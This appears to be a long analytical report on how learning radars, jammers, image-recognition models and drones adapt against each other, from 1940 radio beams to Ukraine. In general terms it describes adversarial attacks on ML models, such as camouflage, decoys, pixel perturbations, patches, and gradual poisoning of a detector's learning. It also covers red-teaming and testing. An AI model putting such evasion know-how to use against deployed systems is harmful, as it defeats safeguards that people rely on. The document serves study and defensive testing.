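A jammer has more trouble scoring itself, since it cannot see whether the enemy's receiver still works. *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (Aissou, Chou and Kim, 2026) simulated a jammer that attacks a radio link. It listens for the short acknowledgement that the receiver sends after each successful message, and for the transmitter leaving the channel, which suggests that the receiver has noticed the attack. Its reward is the share of messages it blocks, minus a penalty whenever it infers that the receiver has detected it. If the penalty is 1, a full-power attack that blocks 90 per cent of messages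 but alerts the receiver scores −0.1, while a weaker one that blocks 40 per cent unnoticed scores 0.4, so the jammer learns to prefer the weaker attack.

### How a learning opponent makes data stale

These loops all use recent experience as a guide to the next pulse. Suppose a radar relies on its last second of contact, which is 1,000 pulses, and the jammer revises its policy every half second. At least half of the radar's data comes from policies the jammer has dropped. The jammer has the same problem, because its record of the radar's habits becomes outdated whenever the radar changes its behavior.

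Discarding old data faster helps only up to a point, because it leaves fewer pulses to learn from. When a radar estimates how often the jammer uses a given frequency, the typical error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 pulses and about 5 points with 100. Using more pulses reduces the error but means relying on older data, so the side that needs fewer pulses to learn has an advantage.

Many researchers take the shortcut that Garrido-Merchán described and simulate a jammer that does not react to the transmitter. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that policies trained against such a jammer fail when a sophisticated jammer adapts.

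### A radar that models its jammer

In *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (April 2026), Liu, Pu and colleagues tried to make a radar learn from as few pulses as possible. In their simulation, each pulse has four parts, and the radar can send each part on any of three frequencies, which gives 81 options. A jammer 100 kilometres away detects the pulse at once and transmits noise on frequencies it chooses. The radar's loss ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how strong the echo is compared with the noise and jamming.

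They compared four learners. Three of them use multiplicative weights, the rule from the two-band example, and differ in how they estimate the cost of each option:

- Exp3, a standard method, learns only from the option it has just used.
- OMD-AME identifies the frequencies that the jammer used and calculates what all 81 options would have cost against them.
- OMD-OME counts what the jammer has done after each recent sequence of moves, and keeps a separate strategy for each sequence.

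The fourth, a deep Q-network, trains a neural network to estimate the value of each option. The table shows roughly how many pulses each learner needed before it could keep the echo at twice the combined strength of noise and jamming (3 decibels). The times are based on the simulated rate of 1,000 pulses a second.

| Jammer's rule | Exp3 | Deep Q-network | OMD-AME | OMD-OME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
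| Fixed mix of two frequencies | 9,000 (9 s) | 40,000 (40 s) | 1,500 (1.5 s) | 8 (0.008 s) |
| Copies frequencies from the radar's last two pulses | Not reached | 200,000 (200 s) | Not reached | 1,200 (1.2 s) |
| Picks one of the two most common recent frequencies, 70:30 | Not reached | 1,200,000 (20 min) | Not reached | 2,200 (2.2 s) |

The large gain in speed could let a radar adapt during an engagement rather than after it. But all three jammers follow preset rules. The first never jams the third frequency, so the radar only has to discover that this frequency is clear. A radar could avoid the second jammer entirely by sending one whole pulse on each frequency in turn. A jammer that learned could spot that rotation within a few pulses.

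Liu and colleagues also prove performance guarantees, but the guarantee is much weaker for OMD-OME, the best performer. With exact measurements, OMD-AME's average loss after N pulses exceeds that of the best single option by at most 2√(ln 81 / N), which falls to 0.1 after about 1,760 pulses. OMD-OME is measured against a stricter standard, the best option for each pulse, and its bound also grows with the number of possible histories. With two pulses of memory and 81 options for each side, there are about 43 million histories, so the bound becomes informative only after some 760 million pulses, or nearly nine days. The simulated radar learned in seconds, probably because simple jammers produce only a few of those histories.

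A jammer that switched rules would cause trouble even for this radar, because OMD-OME weighs all its past observations equally. If the jammer responds to a sequence the same way 400 times and then changes its response, the radar must meet that sequence 400 more times before the new response carries half the weight. The simulation doesn't measure this delay, because each test used a single rule throughout. A jammer could exploit the delay by behaving predictably for several seconds and switching rules when an attack begins.

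Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a slower version of the same trick. For years, an enemy's missile feints to the right before impact in every test flight, and the defender's software learns to aim accordingly. Just before an invasion, the enemy reprograms the missile to feint to the left.

### A detector for unfamiliar jamming

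Aissou and colleagues also tested whether a receiver can recognise a kind of jamming it has not encountered before. The jammer and the detector seem to have taken turns learning, although the paper's title uses the word "co-evolving". First the jammer learned against a fixed detector, which the researchers had trained on normal traffic and three simple jammers. The jammer broke the link more than 80 per cent of the time when the transmitter's signal was at least 15 decibels above the noise. It also did more damage than an earlier learning jammer and triggered fewer inferred detections.

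The researchers then trained three such jammers from different starting points and tested them against a new detector that keeps learning in use. The detector compares each stretch of signal with the types it knows and creates a new category when none fits. It detected between 86 and 92 per cent of the attacks, depending on signal strength, compared with 68 to 76 per cent for an existing method for unknown jamming.

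The jammers' average reward against the new detector was below zero, and staying silent would have scored about zero, so a jammer that was still learning would have had an incentive to change its behaviour. According to the described set-up, these jammers had stopped learning, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have found a way round the new detector too.

A radar's position matters as well as its signal. In *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose sites for several radars in an area of 20 by 120 kilometres containing jammers at known, fixed positions. The program covered about as much ground as older search methods did and found its answer roughly 7,000 times faster. In the model, a radar's view in a given direction worsens abruptly once a jammer falls within its beam,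 and the researchers note that slight changes in position can greatly alter coverage. A good layout could therefore become a poor one if a single jammer moved. A fast program can recalculate at once, but crews still have to drive the radars to their new sites.

### Studies in which both sides learn

Some simulations let the radar and jammer learn together. Liu and colleagues cite work on neural fictitious self-play, a method in which each simulated side learns replies to the other's average past behaviour. Designers usually use it to find a strategy close to equilibrium before the radar is deployed. A radar using such a strategy would be hard to exploit within the game they modelled, but this doesn't show how two systems behave when both keep learning in the field.

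Elliott and colleagues come closer to that situation because their radars run different learning programs and train at the same time, so every choice by one radar changes the conditions for the others. Their new method earned the highest average reward of the main programs they compared, across five simulated settings, and kept collisions low. But these radars all benefit from avoiding interference, since each loses reward when it interferes with another, whereas a jammer benefits from causing it. The mathematical results on coordination and conflict suggest that learning rules that work well in one case may do badly in the other.

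The available example of enemies learning simultaneously is further from real equipment. In the simulated battles of *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), attackers and defenders both learned, and the defenders' survival time repeatedly rose and fell. The researchers think each dip came when the attackers found a new tactic. For instance, the defenders learned to spread out against flanking attacks, which gave the attackers a reason to strike in tandem, and the defenders then had to learn to concentrate. When one side stopped adapting, the other soon stopped improving.

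None of these studies shows that real radars and jammers cycle in the same way. They might, and at thousands of pulses a second they could repeat the cycle many times in one engagement. The simulations support the narrower claim that a learning radar can overcome a simple automatic jammer within seconds if it can observe what the jammer is doing.

### Fooling image recognition

An enemy who uses both camouflage and decoys can make it hard to choose a recognition model's confidence threshold, because a higher threshold rejects more decoys but also misses more real tanks. For example, a model that reports a tank whenever its confidence exceeds 50 per cent might accept 40 of 100 decoys and miss 10 of 100 camouflaged tanks. Raising the threshold to 80 per cent might cut the accepted decoys to 10 but increase the missed tanks to 35. The enemy can observe which error is more common and build more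 decoys or more netting accordingly.

Kuntz describes how an enemy can shape training data without breaking into a computer. In this example, analysts photograph Russian units during winter exercises, when the trees are bare and the equipment stands in the open. The invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the tanks are well camouflaged. The difference in season is accidental, but the Russian army decided what the analysts could photograph during the exercises.

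An attack can also exploit the way a particular model processes images. Kuntz cites a study in which changes to a photograph, too small for people to see, made software label a university building as a dinosaur. Editing pixels requires access to the image file, so in war it is usually easier to change the object itself. Researchers have fooled models with stickers on road signs and with printed patches, but these attacks are harder to carry out reliably because the pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in changing light.

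DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on this problem through Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme that began in 2020. Its most lasting products are public tools for attacking and defending models, including a test bed called Armory and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real places. Researchers can use the photographs to check whether a defence that works on digital images also works on photographed ones. In 2025 DARPA launched Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which tests whole systems instead of models. Its aim is to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground and air vehicles that use AI. Its results on real equipment will probably stay secret.

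In the best-known story about deceiving a detector, from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, eight US Marines tried to reach a robot that engineers had spent days training to recognise people. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one walked disguised as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. This anecdote covers one exercise and gives no error rate for ordinary conditions, but it illustrates that people who know roughly what a model has learned can beat it without special patterns or any knowledge of machine learning. The engineers could have added somersaults to the training data the next day, but the Marines could then have tried something else.

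Using more kinds of sensor should make such tricks harder. Kuntz argues that a vehicle that looks like a Russian tank, gives off the same heat and contains the same metals probably is one. If three sensors each miss a tank 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only once in 1,000 cases. But an enemy will look for measures that defeat all the sensors together, such as a camouflage net that also blocks heat, and the errors will then no longer be independent. Kuntz also points out that better sensors cannot identify whose tank it is when both armies use the same model.

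Engineers near the front can update a model sooner to recognize a new disguise. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer* recounts a July 2022 news report about two software engineers who directly supported an army unit at war. They built a program that helped soldiers find camouflaged targets, and revised it rapidly with the soldiers' help. The account gives no accuracy figures.

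### Testing before deployment

If a model finds every target in 1,000 test photographs, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 3 in 1,000, provided that future photographs come from the same source as the test set. That condition no longer holds if an enemy changes camouflage, and testing on more photographs of the same kind doesn't fix this.

Kuntz distinguishes a model's accuracy, or whether it works for a given use on a given day, from its robustness, or whether it will still work later in a similar but not identical use. A soldier about to fire needs to know the model's accuracy, while a commander planning next month's operation needs to predict its robustness. In June 2025, Kuntz saw no sign that the Pentagon was systematically developing tools for predicting robustness.

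She recommends borrowing methods from business, where models also go out of date. Companies measure how much incoming data differ from the training data, estimate how much this hurts accuracy, and replace the oldest training examples at a set rate. These methods suit gradual change, such as an army slowly repainting its vehicles. They would not warn of the missile that suddenly feints left, because the data look normal until the first attack.

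Worst-case testing comes closer than average scores to what an enemy does. A model that scores 100 per cent in nine kinds of terrain and 50 per cent in the tenth averages 95 per cent, but an enemy who can choose where to fight will choose the tenth. For some models, mathematicians can also prove that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the label. Such proofs don't cover large changes, such as a Marine hiding under a cardboard box.

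Testers can list only the conditions they have thought of, so they also need a red team to search for others after every update, as the Go experiments suggested. The team should report how much effort each success took. A commander learns far more from "the team broke it in three days with a laptop" than from a pass or a fail. If a red team finds nothing within its budget, it has shown only that any weakness would take more than that budget to find.

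Tests should also include opponents that learn. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), a study of software that must cope with false sensor readings, describes three ways to train a system against an adversary: using only the newest adversary, a collection of all earlier ones, or one that learns alongside the system. A military test could use all three. The collection would show whether an update had made the system vulnerable again to an old trick, and the adversary that learns alongside it would show how quickly an enemy could find a new one.

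Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires developers to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. The directive covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not extend to software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets to a commander. A model could therefore be subject to the testing requirement when it guides a missile but not when it helps to write the target list.

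The order to field new commercial models within 30 days of release also leaves a red team little time to train new attacks. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, the Pentagon increased the number of companies approved to supply advanced models for its most secret networks from one to eight on 1 May, without a matching increase in staff or facilities for evaluation. The article argues that rushing can be self-defeating, because operators don't trust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and they work around it.

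After the American Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft for the second time during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US military effectively took it out of use for the rest of the invasion, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Patriot was not a learning system, but its case shows that a few bad errors can lead a force to lose the use of a whole system, which gives even commanders in a hurry a reason to test.

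### Learning after deployment

A system that keeps learning in use soon differs from the version that passed the test. Directive 3000.09 requires new testing when machine learning changes how a weapon operates. Testers can manage this for a recognition model that engineers retrain every month, but they can't retest a radar every time it adjusts its strategy if it does so a thousand times a second. They would have to test the radar's learning rule instead. They could run it from many starting points against many opponents and record the worst results as well as the average.

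An enemy can also corrupt what a system learns, and the detector that Aissou and colleagues built may be vulnerable to this. Whenever a signal fits a known category, the detector shifts the centre of that category slightly towards the signal. The category's boundary can widen but never shrinks. A jammer could start with interference faint enough to pass as normal traffic and then increase it gradually, so that the detector's "normal" category shifts with it. The detector also keeps training on its original labelled examples, which should limit the drift. Aissou and colleagues did not test such an attack.

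A system can develop errors without enemy interference. Kuntz imagines experienced soldiers who first search the villages with the most guerrillas and label many everyday objects there as suspicious. Software trained on those labels then gives tense patrols the wrong expectations about a quieter village. If the patrols' reports become new training data, they can reinforce the error.

Engineers can restrict what a deployed system may learn. For example, they could let a radar learn which tested waveforms to use but not invent new ones, or run a new recognition model beside the old one for a week before anyone acts on the new model's output. Each restriction gives the enemy more time to adapt. A radar limited to tested waveforms is more predictable to its own side and, after enough encounters, to the jammer as well.

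## Wartime records from radio beams to drones in Ukraine

Wartime records show how equipment performs against people who search for weaknesses nobody thought to list, and who may die if they don't find one. Most laboratory tests lack such opponents, but nobody can rerun a battle with one thing changed. Some of the best-dated records come from electronic warfare and go back to 1940.

### Navigation beams over Britain

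German bombers found their targets at night in 1940 by following radio beams from the Continent. With the first system, Knickebein, a pilot heard dots on one side of the beam, dashes on the other and a steady tone in the middle. A second beam crossed the first at the point where the crew should drop its bombs.

British intelligence worked out that German bombers were following radio beams to their targets from an unusually sensitive receiver in a shot-down bomber, secretly recorded conversations between prisoners, and decrypted messages. In June 1940 a British aircraft carrying an amateur radio set from a London shop found two beams that crossed above the Rolls-Royce engine works in Derby. The British first jammed the beams with modified hospital equipment. Later they broadcast dots so that German crews heard the steady tone marking the beam's path in the wrong place and drifted off course.

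The next system, X-Gerät, used narrower beams and a clock that released the bombs automatically. British scientists guessed the layout of the beams correctly but measured the tone as 1,500 hertz when it was 2,000. They thought the error was harmless because a radio operator in a noisy aircraft could hardly hear the difference. But the German receiver had a filter that passed only the 2,000-hertz tone, so the jammers did nothing to stop the raid that destroyed much of central Coventry on 14 November. Engineers found the filter in a receiver from a bomber that had crashed on the Dorset coast on 6 November. They corrected the jammers and disrupted a raid on Birmingham on 19 November.

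A third system, Y-Gerät, used a single beam, and a ground station calculated each aircraft's distance using a signal that the aircraft sent back. The signal happened to use the same frequency as an idle BBC television transmitter in north London. The British used the transmitter to rebroadcast the signal, faintly at first and more strongly each night, and for some time German aircrews and ground controllers blamed each other's equipment. The German air force then gave up on radio navigation over Britain.

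R. V. Jones, the scientist who led the British effort, correctly expected a new German system after each British success, but he could not forecast how it would work or when the British could counter it. He guessed that Y-Gerät had one beam because its code name, Wotan, referred to a one-eyed god, and later learned that the Germans had used the same name for X-Gerät, which had several. The timing of British countermeasures depended on a crash, a measuring error and a spare transmitter. Most of this unpredictability came from secrecy, since the British solved the problem with X-Gerät less than two weeks after capturing a receiver.

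### Foil strips that both sides held back

By 1942 British researchers knew that clouds of foil strips, cut to about half a radar's wavelength, would fill its screen with false echoes. Commanders kept this method, called Window, out of use for more than a year because German bombers could copy it at once. German researchers had made the same discovery, and their leaders held it back for the same reason. Both sides were right that the other would copy the method, but neither knew that the other had already discovered it.

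The Royal Air Force first used Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943 and lost 12 of 791 bombers. The Germans responded by letting fighters hunt without a ground radar guiding each one, and by fitting them with a new radar on a longer wavelength that the existing strips hardly affected. On a raid against Nuremberg on 30 March 1944, the British lost 95 of 795 bombers. Moonlight and a poor choice of route added to those losses, so the German response doesn't explain the whole difference between the two raids, but Window had lost much of its advantage within about eight months. The new radar stayed secret until July 1944, when a German night fighter landed in England by mistake.

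### Patriot errors in 2003

An automated defence can fail badly without any enemy adaptation. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the returning aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no identification signal from it. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles covered threats from around the world and were too broad for Iraq. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system showed the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

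Both errors occurred because engineers had prepared for conditions other than a sky crowded with friendly aircraft. Iraqi forces had done nothing to cause them. An analyst who sees a similar failure in a war between two adapting sides should therefore not assume that the enemy caused it.

### From radio control to cable in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have been adapting to each other since 2022, and both now use machine learning in some of their weapons. The first drones they used mostly relied on ordinary radio links. The American company Skydio had built its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which assumed little jamming. The X2 met those requirements but proved brittle in Ukraine, because it used fixed frequencies and Russian jammers cut its link. Skydio told Kateryna Bondar for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled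 Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement.

Crews on both sides moved to new frequencies, and jammers followed. A Ukrainian soldier told The Times in July 2024 about an attack near Pokrovsk in which Russia brought in hundreds of drone operators using a frequency that Ukrainian jammers did not cover. Several villages had fallen by the time Ukrainian forces adapted. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a Royal United Services Institute study, also includes the episode. The change of frequency was predictable, but Ukrainian forces did not know when or where it would happen, and that was enough for them to lose ground.

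Russian units began using drones on fibre-optic cable in 2024. The drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies and receives the pilot's commands through it, so there is no radio link to jam. Ukraine copied the idea. By September 2026, cable drones made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026) in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*. Countermeasures have mostly been physical, such as nets over roads and shotguns.

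Another countermeasure is to attack the pilots. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe how Rubikon, the Russian drone centre that the Chinese military is studying, hunts drone crews, jammers and small radars. Its teams look for transmissions from powerful drone antennas, which probably helps them find hidden crews. As Ukrainian jammers move back from the front, Russian drones can fly more freely and attack more crews. Radio Free Europe reported in 2025 that Rubikon had destroyed 70 per cent of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade, but that brigade may be the worst case.

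Russia is also trying to protect the radio link in other ways. A Ukrainian intelligence official said that Russia's new Rassvet communications satellites could be used to operate strike drones (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's defence intelligence says Russian forces used Rassvet satellites for “several hours”*). A better cable or satellite link lets a pilot stay in control despite jamming, so jamming does not push both sides steadily towards autonomy. At least in the National Guard, the cable has spread very widely.

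### How machine vision finishes an attack

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft whose pilot watches live video from its camera. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot often loses contact just before impact. Machine vision covers this last stretch. In the two systems that CSIS describes, VGI-9 and a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, it works roughly like this:

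1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by radio. With VGI-9, a pilot who meets jamming on the way can switch on a mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through it.
2. The pilot finds a truck on the screen and presses a switch. The software draws a box around the truck and stores what is inside it.
3. In each new video frame, one program looks for the part of the picture that best matches the stored truck. In The Fourth Law's module, a neural network also refines its outline.
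4. A second program steers the drone to keep the truck in its path, adjusting for wind and for the truck's movement.
5. When the radio link fails, steps 3 and 4 continue until the drone hits.

At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses a 300-metre jamming zone in about 11 seconds. In that time it operates on its own, following a target that a person has chosen. Other products also recognise targets themselves. The Ukrainian company ZIR says its module can detect vehicles and people and lock on from a kilometre away, a distance the same drone would cover in 36 seconds.

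Some Ukrainian long-range drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images while they cross a 60-kilometre belt of satellite jamming along the Russian border. Their planned routes usually have more than 1,000 points. According to the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov, cited in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026), Russia has since fitted its Geran attack drones, a version of the Iranian Shahed, with similar navigation based on Google map imagery.

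### Glide bombs and satellite jamming

The exchange with the clearest dates in this war concerns glide bombs, ordinary bombs to which Russia adds wings and satellite navigation. EurAsian Times' *Russia Losing Battlefield Advantage! Ukraine Cripples Moscow’s “Hardest Hitting” Weapon* reported that Fighterbomber, a Russian military blogger, complained on 25 February 2025 that Ukrainian jamming made the bombs miss. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate a Russian failure. In March the German analyst Thomas Theiner told Charter97, a Belarusian news site, that Russia would soon find a way round the jamming, perhaps with more antennas, corrected receiver software or another form of navigation.

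He was largely right about the method. The bombs carry an antenna with several elements, and the receiver compares the signals at each element to cancel those coming from a jammer's direction. In principle, an antenna with n elements can cancel n − 1 jammers in different directions. Russia had gone from four elements to eight by March 2024, and 12-element versions appeared in April 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026). Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia now mass-produces a version with 16. If so, a defender who once needed four well-spaced jammers to overload the antenna would now need 16.

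Journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty tried to measure the effect by counting craters in satellite photographs. Near Selydove in June 2025 they found 704 craters, 285 of them outside open fields, in areas more likely to contain troops and buildings. Bombs falling at random would have left about 218 craters in those areas, so the actual number was 1.3 times higher than chance would predict. In part of the Huliaipole front between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5.

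The journalists stress that they don't know what the Russian crews were aiming at. Fields must also cover more of the ground near Huliaipole than near Selydove, because the ratio near Huliaipole was 3.5, while the ratio near Selydove could not have gone above about 3.2 even if every bomb had landed outside the fields. This difference makes the comparison less exact, but it probably doesn't explain the whole rise. *Russia's glide bombs are wildly inaccurate* (Aris, 2026) argues that Russia relies on numbers rather than accuracy, having launched 8,385 glide bombs in July. Both claims could be true, since a bomb can be much more accurate than last year's and still miss a bunker.

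Theiner's "soon" is harder to judge. The 12-element antenna appeared within weeks, but Texty dates the noticeable gain in accuracy to late 2025 and early 2026, at least nine months after Fighterbomber's complaint. Texty also reports that accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, and suggests that Ukrainian jammers may be catching up. None of the sources attributes any part of this exchange to machine learning.

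### Interceptors and air defence

Ukraine's air force said that Russia launched 728 drones on the night of 8 July 2025 and that 711 of them failed to get through. It said it shot down 296, while the other 415 disappeared from radar or were jammed. Some of the 728 were decoys without a serious warhead. The interception rate of 98 per cent therefore combines several outcomes, and gunners and interceptors shot down only 41 per cent of the drones. Image navigation on the Geran matters because it could weaken jamming, and the drones that were jammed or lost from radar made up more than half of that night's total.

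During 2025 Ukraine began to rely more on interceptor drones, small fast aircraft that ram an attacker or explode beside it. They cost far less than an air-defence missile and can catch a propeller-driven Geran, which flies at under 200 kilometres an hour. Russia responded with a jet-powered version that flies at more than 300 kilometres an hour. The Ukrainian analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko said in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in 2026 that Ukraine still had no full answer to the jets and should have started preparing one in January 2024. He thought Ukraine was ahead in technology but often behind in responding to new threats. Because jets were a foreseeable response, he considered the failure organisational.

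The sharpest drop in performance was against ballistic missiles. Using air force data compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience in London, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Ukraine had intercepted 37 per cent of them in August and 6 per cent in September. Officials thought Russia had changed the missiles to dive or swerve late in flight, which made them harder for Patriot to hit. This resembles Kuntz's example of the missile that suddenly feints the other way. But the monthly rates are based on small numbers of missiles, and a shortage of interceptors or a change of targets could also have lowered them.

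Russia changes its expensive missiles less often than its drones. In May 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry listed four main upgrades to the Kh-101 cruise missile since February 2022 (Jennings, 2026, *Kyiv charts Kh-101 upgrades as Russia seeks to foil Ukrainian defences*), or about one a year.

### Naval drones in the Black Sea

Ukraine first sent a group of explosive boats against the Russian fleet at Sevastopol on 29 October 2022. Pilots steered them remotely by satellite link. Russia put barriers across harbour entrances, patrolled with helicopters and moved many of its most valuable ships east to Novorossiysk. Ukrainian crews began to attack in packs, and in February and March 2024 Ukraine's military intelligence claimed to have sunk the missile corvette Ivanovets, the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov and the patrol ship Sergei Kotov.

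Ukraine armed some of its drone boats with anti-aircraft missiles because helicopters had become one of the main threats to them. Ukraine says one boat shot down a Russian helicopter on 31 December 2024 and another shot down a fighter jet in May 2025. In August 2025, almost three years after the first raid on Sevastopol, Russia used its own naval drone to hit the Ukrainian reconnaissance ship Simferopol in the Danube delta.

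The Hudson report's theory relies partly on this campaign, which does support the idea that fast adaptation can produce a lasting advantage. Ukraine's lead at sea lasted for years, unlike most advantages on land, perhaps partly because Russia cannot quickly replace or redesign a warship. However, the most important changes were to hulls, weapons and tactics, and people controlled the boats, so the campaign provides little evidence about software that learns.

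### Where the hit rates come from

The most quoted claim about AI in this war is that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. It comes from Bondar's report for CSIS, which draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology. Breaking Defense (2025) repeated the claim on the day the report appeared, so the two count as one source. Neither army has published a trial that gave similar crews the same targets and put machine vision on half of the drones.

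Front-line operators told Bondar that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times what such a pilot already achieves, rather than three or four times. This suggests that machine vision helps inexperienced pilots most.

Jakub Jajcay, who fought in Ukraine, wrote about it in War on the Rocks in June 2025. According to his figures, as cited by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 43 per cent of FPV missions hit, about 31 per cent failed because of jamming and another 10 per cent failed to detonate. If machine vision had prevented every jamming failure, the hit rate would have been at most 74 per cent, or 1.7 times as high. That rate is close to Bondar's upper range, but the baseline is much higher than Bondar's.

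Such rates also depend on what counts as a mission. A crew that doesn't fly in bad weather can leave those days out, and a maker may count only the drones that got far enough to lock on. The meaning of "hit" varies too. CSIS notes that current systems usually reach a tank or trench but may miss the weak point that would destroy it.

### How long an update takes

Reports of the update cycle in Ukraine usually describe only part of it. The times below cover different kinds of change.

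| Change | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Record enough sound for microphones to recognise a new drone | About a week | CSIS, on the Zvook network |
| Copy an enemy's drone hardware | A matter of weeks | CSIS |
| Fit a target-recognition module to another type of drone | Several weeks to a month | CSIS, on ZIR |
| Go from eight to 12 antenna elements on glide bombs | 13 months between first reports | Militarnyi |
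| Develop a drone to replace one that jamming had defeated | About two years | CSIS, on Skydio |

Zvook comes closest to a full cycle. It is a network of microphones that covers about 20,000 square kilometres of Ukraine and identifies drones and missiles by their sound. Once its engineers have recorded a new drone and retrained the model, they can update every station remotely. But somebody first has to notice that the drone is new, and the reported week doesn't include training or testing. A change will take much longer to spread across the force if drone units have to swap radios by hand.

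Ryan argues in *Adaptation War* that even if AI collects and distributes lessons, people must still accept and apply them. He thinks Ukraine often innovates first but Russia has become quick to follow, and both now learn faster than in 2022.

### Combat footage as training data

Ukrainian engineers usually start with public image-recognition models and retrain them on footage from the front. They prefer small models because these run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. According to CSIS, companies gather examples from their own missions and from social media, and the defence ministry lets some companies train models on selected military data in a protected environment.

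Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected 2 million hours of footage. VPK.name, a Russian defence site relaying the British outlet Forces News, gives this total as 228 years of front-line video. The figure doesn't show how much of the footage is labelled or useful. The VPK.name article also says that Britain announced £500,000 in March 2026 for A1, a Ukrainian defence AI centre that aims to shorten the path from front-line data to updated drones.

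Footage of older disguises may be of little use against a new one. The collection is also incomplete. When jamming cuts a drone's video link, the recording at the pilot's end stops, so engineers have the fewest pictures of the final seconds, when the software has to work alone.

### How much runs without a pilot

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that Russia and Ukraine were adding limited machine learning to new drone models, mainly for tasks such as navigation and locking on to a target. A year later people still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch of the flight, according to Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) in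 the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

*The Rise Of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar In Ukraine’s Drone Campaign* (Kasapoğlu, July 2026) described the war more expansively, as a battle "fought at machine speed and dictated by algorithms". *Ukranian Drones*, by a reporter who visited manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units over 18 months, lists the functions that now run autonomously, from take-off to recognition, pursuit and the final strike. The list shows what some drones can do, but not how often crews use all of those functions on one flight. Iryna Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian missile and drone maker Fire Point, told UNN in 2026 that her company uses image matching for final corrections and that a person should still make the final decision. Makers have a commercial reason to promote autonomy and a political reason to stress human control, so their statements are weak evidence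 either way.

Evidence to late 2026 suggests that machine vision commonly helps in the last seconds of an attack, while a person usually chooses the target. No public source gives a reliable figure for the share of strikes carried out this way, and the 2024 purchase is too old to base an estimate on.

Published accounts of how these systems fail are mostly general. CSIS reports that recognition gets worse in fog, snow, darkness and towns, and that decoys and camouflage confuse both software and people. In the same report, CSIS also says the software can detect decoys that fool the human eye. Both may happen, depending on the decoy and how recently engineers retrained the model, but CSIS gives no error rates. An expert warned in UNN that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop a fault and threaten friendly troops or civilians. That is a prediction, and nobody has published a count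 of such cases.

### Selective reporting and AI's own effect

Both armies publish videos of their hits but seldom of their misses, which affects even simple counts. The pro-Russian website LostArmour recorded 898 strikes by Lancet attack drones in 2022 and 2023 and just over 1,800 in 2024, about 2,700 in all. Yet the open-source trackers that Ruzic cites had recorded about 2,800 by the middle of 2024.

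Kaushal and Cranny-Evans used LostArmour's data to test whether Lancets reduced Russia's need for artillery. They compared weekly Lancet strikes with recorded shelling in three sectors over about 130 weeks. Weeks with more Lancet strikes tended to have less shelling, with correlations of around −0.3. This could mean that precise drones replaced shells, or that Russia used Lancets because it was short of shells. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans then tested whether Lancet strikes came before the drop in shelling. Their largest estimate, for a gap of three weeks, was −0.28, but its 95 per cent range, from −0.64 to 0.08, included zero effect.

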